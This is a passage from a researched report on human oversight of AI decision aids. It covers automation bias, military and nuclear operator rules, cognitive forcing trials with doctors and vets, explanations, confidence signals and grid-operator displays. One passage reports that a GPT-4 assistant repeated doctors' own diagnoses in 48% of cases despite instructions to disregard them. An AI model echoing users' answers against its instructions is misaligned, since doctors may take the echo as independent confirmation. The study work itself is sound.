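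### Military guidance

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. International guidance on military AI is written for states, and much of it is voluntary.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use military AI or approve its use. The training should teach them enough about a system's capabilities and limitations to judge when to use it, and reduce the risk of automation bias. This goes further than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because the stated aim is to reduce the bias, not just to make people aware of it. The declaration also calls for rigorous testing of military AI but does not require states to test whether trained personnel reject wrong recommendations.

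The 2023 report of the United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons included appropriate training and instructions for human operators among the measures that states should take when necessary. It included no test of whether the training and instructions work. The group's mandate concerns autonomous weapons, so its work is less relevant to systems that propose a target and leave the attack to people.

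France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, gives more practical recommendations in *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*. Recommendation 5 calls for ergonomic studies under real operational conditions, including degraded ones. The factors the committee lists include fatigue, stress, competence, the transparency of the system and the complexity of the surroundings. An officer who catches errors when rested may miss them after a night without sleep, with only half the sensor data available.

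Recommendation 7, on training, is that personnel should understand the documents that explain a system and, above all, be able to detect when an AI function is degraded, contaminated or inadequate, and know that they need to take back control. The committee wants to prevent people from simply going along with the system's results. This describes the ability an operator needs more precisely than "AI literacy" does, because a soldier might be able to explain how a neural network learns and still not notice that an enemy is feeding it false data.

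Under recommendation 8, personnel should keep training in the basics of their trade so that they can act or fight when the AI is degraded or absent. The committee regards these basic skills as the foundation of human judgement, so the training would also help personnel question the AI when it is working. Bainbridge raised a similar concern, that operators lose the skills they need to take over.

The committee treats doubt about an AI result as legitimate, even when it comes from intuition. An unsure commander should make the necessary checks when possible and may decide against the system. But the committee also expects armed forces to automate more tasks during intense combat, such as when an enemy launches too many attacks at once for people to handle. If a decision-maker is overloaded, the system should be reliable enough to propose "reflex solutions". Operators will therefore depend most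 on the AI when they have the least time to question it, which makes testing in realistic conditions more important.

These recommendations come from an advisory body, and none sets a pass mark. Recommendation 5 calls for evidence about how people work with the system, and the committee wants errors in tests and operations recorded. Recommendation 7 names an ability but does not require an exercise to test it. An examiner could do so by secretly degrading a system during an exercise and seeing who notices.

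### Requirements for individual operators

Under the texts above, operators mostly have only the duties that their employer, commander or profession imposes. Under the AI Act, however, an individual who uses AI professionally and works independently, such as a doctor in private practice, can be a deployer and so have a deployer's duties.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators individually and requires them to keep proving their competence under long-standing rules in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Licence holders go through repeated requalification programmes of up to two years each. They must pass a comprehensive written examination in each programme and an annual operating test, which covers a sample of practical abilities such as recognising alarms, interpreting instrument readings and taking the right action. To keep a licence active,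 an operator normally also has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter.

This requires operators to prove their performance in a way that the AI Act's articles do not. An operator who completes a course must still pass the test, and the minimum number of shifts is meant to keep operators familiar with the plant.

However, the rules were written for reactor faults, not for plausible but wrong advice from an AI. An examiner could adapt the operating test by having an AI assistant propose a harmful action during a simulated fault. Even a good result would show only that operators can catch errors when they know someone is examining them. They might do worse on an ordinary night shift, after months without a noticeable mistake by the assistant.

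### Do these duties shift blame to the operator?

Critics worry that requirements for human oversight give companies someone to blame. After an accident, the developer can point to the override button and the employer to the training certificate, and both can argue that the operator knew about automation bias and could have refused the AI's proposal. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

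The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car shows how this can happen. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, US accident investigators found that the distraction had kept the driver from acting in time and that Uber had not done enough to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. The driver was plainly careless, but Uber had given her a kind of monitoring task that people are known to do badly.

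The AI Act arguably protects overseers from being blamed for a system's errors, contrary to what critics fear. Articles 14 and 26 put duties on companies, including the duty to give overseers real authority. Without these duties, a company could still put an untrained person in front of a system and blame that person for its errors. The French committee likewise wants clearly defined responsibilities for everyone from manufacturers and programmers to users and commanders. The EDPS argues that an accident should lead to an investigation of the whole system. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should look at how many alerts the system produced and whether the procedures left time to respond.

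Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to oversee a system effectively is not morally responsible for the outcome. This applies even to a certified operator who had forty seconds to check a proposal that takes five minutes to check.

These replies are convincing about who should be responsible, but employers, courts and the public often assign blame with limited evidence. A training record and a working override button are easy to produce after an accident. An operator will find it much harder to show that almost anyone would have made the same mistake. Rules that require only training and features such as override buttons may therefore create evidence against the operator without requiring anyone to show that the task was feasible.

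Proof of performance would make the comparison fairer. Suppose an operator accepts a wrong AI proposal and a blackout follows. The grid company had already tested 40 trained operators on a similar proposal, under normal workload, and 30 had accepted it. The company could hardly call this operator unusually careless, and it would have to explain why it put the assistant into service. If 38 of the 40 had rejected the proposal, the company would have a stronger case that its safeguards were sound and that something had gone wrong on that shift. Investigators would still need to find out whether the operator had been careless, exhausted or busy with other alarms.

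## Does judging the case before seeing the AI's proposal help?

The Greek teachers could see which answers were right but still didn't fully correct the wrong mark. Some designers try to prevent such lapses by delaying the AI's proposal or adding a step before the operator can accept it, which researchers call cognitive forcing. In the best-known form, operators record their own answer before they see the AI's. This tends to make people follow the AI less, which helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right. Three trials with doctors and vets found no overall improvement over showing the AI's answer first.

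### How cognitive forcing works

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt routine decisions. It is based on dual-process theory in psychology, according to which people make most decisions quickly, by rules of thumb, and rarely switch to slow analysis because it takes effort. Cognitive forcing tries to trigger that analysis at the moment of decision, whereas training tries to change the operator's habits beforehand.

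One approach is to have operators record their own answer before they see the AI's. A radiologist, for example, reads a scan with the AI's marks hidden and enters a diagnosis. The AI's diagnosis then appears, and the radiologist keeps or changes the original one. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also makes any disagreement obvious, which gives the radiologist a reason to look again. The drawbacks are that the radiologist must read every case in full without the AI's help, then do the unwelcome work of reconsidering a decision that felt finished.

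With a forced delay, the proposal appears only after a fixed time, such as 30 seconds. Designers hope that operators will form a hypothesis while they wait and then compare the proposal with it, but the delay does not require them to think about the case. The delay is also the same for easy and hard cases. With a 30-second delay, an operator who receives 60 proposals an hour would spend half of each hour waiting.

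A third design shows the proposal only when the operator asks for it. People sometimes resist advice they did not ask for, and they may read it more carefully if they chose to see it. This design adds almost no time, but an operator can ask for the proposal out of habit on every case. An operator who never asks misses any warning it contains about a problem they had not noticed.

Finally, the system may require operators to write a reason before accepting a proposal. An operator who can't think of one has found a gap in their own understanding. But writing takes time, and busy operators may paste in the same sentence again and again.

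Requiring operators to write a reason for accepting a proposal slows acceptance, while requiring one for rejecting it makes acceptance the easy choice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, suggest requiring a written reason from radiologists who disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. They compare this to child welfare hotlines where staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call about a child whom the system rates as high-risk. Such a rule may make sense if the AI is more accurate than the staff, but it would probably increase over-reliance.

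### The experiment that made the idea popular

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the first three forms on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each picture of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something low in carbohydrates that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave the right advice on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

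Some participants worked without the AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation, and some of them also saw a note when the AI was unsure. The rest used one of three cognitive forcing designs: they answered first and could then update their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. Each participant tried two designs and answered twelve scored questions in each.

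| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct picks when the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a simple delay.

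Cognitive forcing did not improve overall performance. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing. This loss of about 5 percentage points is a rough estimate and could be partly chance. If it is real, it nearly cancels out the 19-point gain on wrong suggestions, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

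An AI used at work should be wrong less often than that. If only 50 of 1,000 proposals were wrong and the same rates applied, cognitive forcing would lead operators to correct about 10 more of the AI's errors, but also to get about 48 more cases wrong when the AI was right. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong proposal did at least five times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If a company lets its staff choose the interface, they may therefore pick the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

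Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort, and concluded that cognitive forcing mostly benefited high scorers. That is true of the full task, which was to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, high scorers improved from 2% to 11% on this task, while low scorers went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove, with high scorers going from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%. Low scorers therefore noticed more of the AI's errors too, and their main difficulty was finding the best replacement.

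With cognitive forcing, high scorers trusted the AI less and liked the system less, while low scorers' ratings barely changed. The people who gained most may therefore be the first to complain. Buçinca and colleagues suggest adapting the interface to the person, with stricter measures for people who are less inclined to think hard.

### Trials with doctors and vets

Professionals may respond differently from the online workers in the meal experiment. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight entered their own diagnosis first. Those who judged first followed the AI less often. They reported 65% of the findings it flagged, compared with 71% in the other group.

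That independence helped little because it applied to good advice as well as bad. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, when the AI was wrong, the vets who judged first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw the AI's assessment immediately. When the AI was right, the vets who judged first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the other group. These differences are small and could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the other group.

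The vets who judged first revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. Their final diagnoses differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was 4 percentage points more accurate. Each finding was either present or absent, so whenever a vet and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The disagreements in which the AI was right must therefore have made up about 7.5% of all findings, and those in which the vet was right about 3.5%. So when the vets kept an answer that differed from the AI's, the AI was right about two times out of three.

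Lay people can be just as stubborn. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction. They changed their answer in only a minority of cases. The experimenters thought this was probably because they had told participants that the computer was right only 68% of the time, but answering first may have mattered too.

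Judging first did not slow the vets down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the vets who judged first found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and gave it much lower ratings for speeding up their work. If staff see an AI as a nuisance that appears after the work is done, they may stop reading its output.

A randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 was a more severe test. In it, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. According to Neely's (2026) commentary on the study, *A human in the loop is not a control*, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

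One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. Neely reports that this did not improve performance. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. This is the opposite of what cognitive forcing should do, because a method that protects people from bad advice should help most when all the advice is bad.

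The result is hard to explain from these figures alone. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. If the mismatch misled the physicians' own judgement, recording an answer first may have committed them to a mistake. Alternatively, they may have answered correctly at first and then changed their answer. The accuracy of their first answers would help distinguish these explanations. Chance could also account for part of the gap, because dividing 48 physicians between two groups leaves few in each.

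Neely also lists ways the study differed from ordinary work. It tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. The study is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that the method can fail when operators most need it.

According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of 373 people tested three cognitive forcing measures in assessments of whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence. None reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, and they did especially little for participants with a low need for cognition.

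### Trials with language models

A language model can discuss a case instead of just displaying a label, which might make disagreements easier to resolve. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested this with 70 US doctors and a customised GPT-4. The doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. Some saw the AI's analysis first. Others worked out their own answers with conventional resources, gave them to the AI, and then read its analysis and a comparison of the two views.

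The doctors who judged first scored an average of 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the test that matter most for treatment.

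Unlike the vets, these doctors often changed their answers, mostly for the better. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The written comparison may have helped by showing why the AI disagreed, but the trial did not test a version without it. The researchers did not plant wrong advice, and the AI scored 87% on its own, so a doctor could do well by mostly agreeing with it. The trial shows that doctors who judge a case first can still use good advice, but it gives little evidence of how many AI errors they would catch.

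Everett and colleagues also found a problem with the AI's independence when they compared 58 cases from the two groups. When the AI received the doctor's answers along with the case, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened even though the AI's instructions were to disregard the doctor's answers.

If an AI repeats a doctor's own answer, the doctor could mistake the repetition for confirmation. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. Developers can avoid this repetition by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and by hiding its analysis until the doctor has finished.

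In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried a different approach with 214 participants who used a language model for writing tasks. The model produced a draft and a plan describing the steps behind it. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to answer short questions about the plan's assumptions, a second answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

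The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not add to participants' mental workload. Asking both kinds seemed no better and possibly worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a developer who relied on user feedback would have chosen the less effective design. Reviewing a draft is very different from reading a scan, but this method has an advantage over judging first because people can question a plan they could not have produced themselves.

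### When judging first can help

To catch a wrong proposal, an operator who judges the case first must usually reach the right answer alone and then keep it when the AI disagrees. The catch rate is roughly the product of the two probabilities. For example, an operator who reaches the right answer in 80% of the cases the AI gets wrong, and keeps it 90% of the time, catches 72% of the AI's errors. If the operator keeps it only 30% of the time, the catch rate drops to 24%. An operator who reaches the right answer in only 40% of those cases, but keeps it 90% of the time, catches 36%.

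Participants in the meal experiment mainly had trouble with the second step. On questions the AI got wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, but people using it with cognitive forcing did so only 27% of the time. Many of them could probably have found the right answer alone but followed the AI instead. The vets had the opposite problem and gave their own view so much weight that they ignored a more accurate system.

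Whether such stubbornness does more good than harm depends on how good the operator's own judgment is. In the earlier invented example, 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and accepting a wrong one does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, so accepting everything causes 500 units of harm. Suppose instead that an operator judges each case first and never changes the answer, and that any mistake on a case the AI also gets wrong counts as accepting a wrong proposal.

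| Share of cases the operator gets right alone | Harm from wrong proposals | Harm from rejecting right proposals | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 190 | 290 |
| 60% | 200 | 380 | 580 |

An operator with 80% unaided accuracy does much better than someone who accepts every AI proposal, but an operator with 60% does worse. The break-even point is about 66%. This calculation assumes that the operator is equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. But a blurred scan may lead both the operator and the AI to the wrong answer, which would make judging first less useful. The break-even point also rises as the AI improves, and an operator's unaided accuracy may fall if they get out of practice.

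Operators would do better still if they investigated their disagreements with the AI, but recording an answer first does not ensure that they will. When the vets saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had judged first wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% for the other group. A hospital could instead require a second reader whenever the first reader and the AI disagree about a critical finding. This would take more staff time, but only on cases where either the reader or the AI must be wrong.

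Buçinca and colleagues propose another way to limit the burden, by using cognitive forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. The system would have to predict those cases, perhaps from its own uncertainty. Relying on uncertainty would miss the errors made with high confidence, which operators are most likely to accept.

Judging first suits tasks that the operator can complete alone in the time available, such as reading an X-ray. It suits the grid operator less well, because the assistant's search is too large to repeat by hand. The operator could still record part of an answer before seeing the proposal, such as the likely cause of the overload and which lines have little spare capacity. The system could then show the proposal and prompt the operator to list its assumptions, as in the writing experiment. An operator who has to list the planned maintenance and the demand forecast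 may notice that one of them is out of date.

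## Do explanations, confidence signals and checking tools help?

An interface can give operators more information for judging a proposal, instead of asking them to judge the case first. Explanations help people catch errors when they make a proposal much easier to check. Otherwise, they often lead people to accept more proposals, whether right or wrong. Accuracy warnings improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning in one trial, but a warning system can't expose errors it misses. Operators could catch some of those errors with displays that show the limits of the process, as Mussi and colleagues propose for power grids, railways and air traffic.

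### Explanations that win agreement

Many studies appeared to show that people decide better when an AI explains its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people working alone classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51% accuracy. They reached 75% with the AI's help, but the AI reached 87% by itself. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if they had stopped checking its answers.

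Bansal's team therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.

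Seeing the AI's answer and confidence made people more accurate on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on this. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out.

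A highlighted phrase shows why the AI's answer might be right, but not whether it is right. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, a reader who sees the praise highlighted may stop reading before the complaint. In a pilot study, highlighting evidence for both answers reduced this problem. In the main experiment, neither this method nor replacing the AI's highlights with phrases chosen by a person significantly improved accuracy.

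On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people found the AI's mistakes on these reviews obvious. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could have become warier of the AI.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that people often don't check an AI's answer because checking takes about as much effort as doing the task themselves. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they tested this using mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake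 by following the line.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which were hard to solve alone. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because participants had to trace each step on the maze themselves. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them accepted a wrong exit.

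Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. This suggests that over-reliance depends partly on how much effort people choose to make.

An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the AI's answer easy enough to be worthwhile, a principle consistent with both these results and those of Bansal's team. The highlighted route made checking easy enough in large mazes, but participants given highlighted words in a review still had to read the whole review to be sure of the answer, which meant doing the task themselves.

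This principle can be demanding. Suppose one proposal in 20 is wrong, and accepting a wrong one gives the operator an hour of extra work. A check that always finds the error saves an average of three minutes per proposal, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. If the AI improves until one proposal in 200 is wrong, the check has to take less than 18 seconds. Much longer checks are justified where an error could cause a blackout or a death, but most of that harm falls on other people, and a tired operator may not give it full weight.

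Without a separate measure of effort, the principle can also fit almost any result. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that the highlighted route would help in the medium-sized mazes as well. When it didn't, they suggested that those mazes were not hard enough. They did try to provide a separate measure in a further experiment, where people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

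A more practical limitation is that every wrong answer in these experiments came with a visible mistake. A language model may instead give a convincing, easy-to-read argument for a wrong answer, with no visible mistake for the operator to find. The argument also may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

### Later evidence on explanations

A later experiment with language models fits the principle. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check a claim against its source, and a contradiction can reveal a mistake without outside research. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports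 that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

An experiment with 101 US radiologists had less clear results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI, and the others saw advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats.

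| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | Ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons | One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI's first or only diagnosis | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
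| Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. The reasoning therefore does not seem to have improved their ability to catch the AI's errors, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists identify and correct them.

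Part of the gain probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 15 of 20 cases to 16. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for the accuracy of the advice, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Spitzer's team notes that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help made a larger difference.

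The list of five gave the worst results, although doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it. The AI made different mistakes in each format, so some of the gap may come from the cases themselves. Even so, the result is a warning for designers of control-room tools that present ranked options, because an operator may compare the options carefully without asking whether all of them are bad.

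Explanations could still help reduce under-reliance. In the targeting experiments with Israeli military personnel, explanations made participants less reluctant to use information from an AI. But if an explanation makes operators more likely to accept every proposal, it helps those who are too sceptical and harms those who already accept too much.

### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows operators how likely a proposal is to be right, so they can concentrate on the doubtful ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of one such signal with 72 physicians registered in Pakistan, all of whom had completed at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT or a similar system.

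Each physician judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, orange or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

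Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Qazi and colleagues report in a preprint that the group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be slight or substantial.

This is encouraging because both groups had already had AI training, so the signals seem to have added something that training had not. But the score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong recommendations and how much from making better use of right ones. The trial also tested the reminder and the coloured lights together, so either could have produced most of the benefit. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so the physicians had far more errors to find than they should meet at work.

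### When the system is confidently wrong

According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, the light was red if the rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. A wrong recommendation would therefore get a green light if all three models missed the error.

Using models from different families makes this less likely. But like the two people who must both confirm a biometric match, the models may make some of the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on much the same medical texts.

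In an invented example of how a confidence signal affects an operator's work, an assistant again makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong. The signal marks 40 of the wrong proposals red, along with 95 right ones.

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 40 | 10 |
| Right proposals | 95 | 855 |
| Share that are wrong | 30% | 1.2% |

An operator who checks only the 135 red proposals and finds nine in ten of the errors among them will catch 36 of the 50 wrong proposals, or 72%. The earlier Operator B caught about the same share, 70%, but had to judge all 1,000 proposals without a signal.

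The two operators miss different errors, though. If confident errors are no harder to spot than others, B would catch about seven of the ten wrong proposals marked green, while the operator who trusts the signal would catch none. A signal can also fail just when conditions change. If an unusual storm leads the signal to mark only 10 of the 50 wrong proposals red, the operator who trusts it will catch nine of the 50, or 18%, and see fewer warnings than usual.

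The experiment with beer and book reviews had a similar pattern. For each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes. Seven were among the 25 answers it was least confident about, along with 18 correct answers. The eighth was among the 25 it was most confident about, where participants had little reason to look for it.

Bansal and colleagues tried to use this pattern by showing evidence for both answers only when the AI was less confident. Participants agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, possibly because people who doubt the AI's answer still have to find the right one. Similarly, a grid operator who sees a red light on a proposed switching action knows to be careful, but not which line will overload.

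A confidence figure is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning about 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are right. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and Bansal's team had to correct the AI's figures using separate test data. Such corrections may fail when new cases differ from the test data.

### Showing the limits of the process

An operator can catch an error that the AI reports with high confidence by comparing the proposal with something other than the AI's assessment. Ecological interface design is one way to provide that comparison. It displays the limits that physical laws and the purposes of the work place on any action, whether a person or a machine takes it. These limits form a safe envelope, and the operator can see whether a proposal stays inside it without knowing how the AI found the proposal.

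Suppose an overloaded grid line carries 112% of its permitted current. The assistant proposes opening a breaker, which would reduce this to 94% but raise a neighbouring line from 80% to 96%. A written explanation could truthfully mention only that the action clears the overload. An ecological display would show the expected load on both lines next to their limits, so the operator would notice that the neighbouring line would have almost no spare capacity left.

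The display could also show what would happen if another line failed. Grid operators normally have to keep the network within its limits even after losing any single element (the N−1 standard). If one such loss would push the neighbouring line to 120%, the proposal removes the present overload but leaves the grid one failure away from a new overload. The operator could then look for a different action, or accept this one for a short time while a power station changes its output.

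This resembles the maze in which the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Both designs show the limit and the proposal in the same picture, so a violation stands out. The maze result is only indirect support, because walls are fixed and visible, whereas software has to calculate the future load on a power line from measurements and forecasts.

Mussi and colleagues combine ecological interface design with the Joint Control Framework, a method for describing how people and machines share work over time. Designers use the first to decide what to show and how, and the second to decide when to show it. An operator with nine minutes to decide might first see only the lines that the proposal affects, then open the full N−1 results if one of those lines looks doubtful. Both methods come from research on people working with automation in general, and Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that this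 research has not yet produced a standard design procedure.

### Five forms of support for a grid operator

Intuitive display is one of five forms of support that Mussi and colleagues describe. The grid examples in this table are illustrations, except for the regional goal in the first row, which comes from their article.

| Form of support | What the assistant could do for a grid operator | State of the evidence |
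|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Show how each action helps reach a goal, such as cutting the load in one region by 20% | Tested with radiologists and lay participants, with mixed results |
| Exploration | Let the operator try another breaker or a later start and see the simulated result | Proposed |
| Prompting reflection | Ask which forecast the proposal depends on most | Tested in diabetes prediction and writing tasks, with less over-reliance |
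| Mirroring | Show operators that they rarely run a simulation when several alarms are active | Proposed |
| Intuitive display | Draw the expected loads and voltages next to their limits | Proposed for grids; a similar idea worked in the maze experiment |

None of the experiments in the table involved grid operators. Some of the evidence on prompting reflection comes from the writing experiment described earlier. *First Impressions* (2026) also cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. It is unclear whether reflection questions would still work after an operator had answered them hundreds of times.

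Mussi's team favours exploration over simple explanations, which they think often require blind trust. An operator who changes a proposal and watches the result can learn how the grid behaves and where the assistant tends to go wrong. This would also restore some of the practice that Bainbridge thought operators lose when they only monitor a machine. But exploring takes time. If each simulation takes two minutes to set up and read, an operator with nine minutes can try at most four alternatives, and probably fewer while answering calls from field crews.

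For railways, they also suggest reversing the usual roles, so that a dispatcher proposes a way to reschedule delayed trains and the AI checks it. The dispatcher then stays in practice and can't simply approve a finished answer, although the AI may wrongly approve a bad plan. This suits problems that a person can solve reasonably well in time. On the grid, the assistant might have to do the search when there are too many possible switching actions.

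Mirroring addresses the operator's own habits. An operator may believe that they check every drastic proposal, while the log shows that they skip the check late in a night shift. A fair comparison would have to account for the difficulty of the cases. Employers could also use the records to discipline staff, which would give operators a reason to run simulations just to have them logged, without reading the results.

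Checking tools can add to the workload that makes people skip checks. Mussi and colleagues want AI to reduce the number of screens and tools operators must watch, so a separate window for each form of support would partly work against that aim. Operators may also come to trust a checking tool as uncritically as they trusted the AI, particularly if it nearly always shows that a proposal is safe.

Even a well-designed display cannot provide an independent check if it uses the same data as the assistant. If a faulty sensor shows a neighbouring line at 60% of its limit when the true figure is 85%, the assistant may propose sending too much power through that line, and the display will show the proposal safely inside the limits. To catch the error, the operator would need a second measurement or a reason to doubt the first.

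## How can a developer test whether operators will catch errors?

A developer can put working operators in a realistic simulation, plant wrong proposals among the right ones and count how many the operators reject. To claim with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 10% of such errors, the developer needs to plant at least 29 independent ones, and the operators must catch them all.

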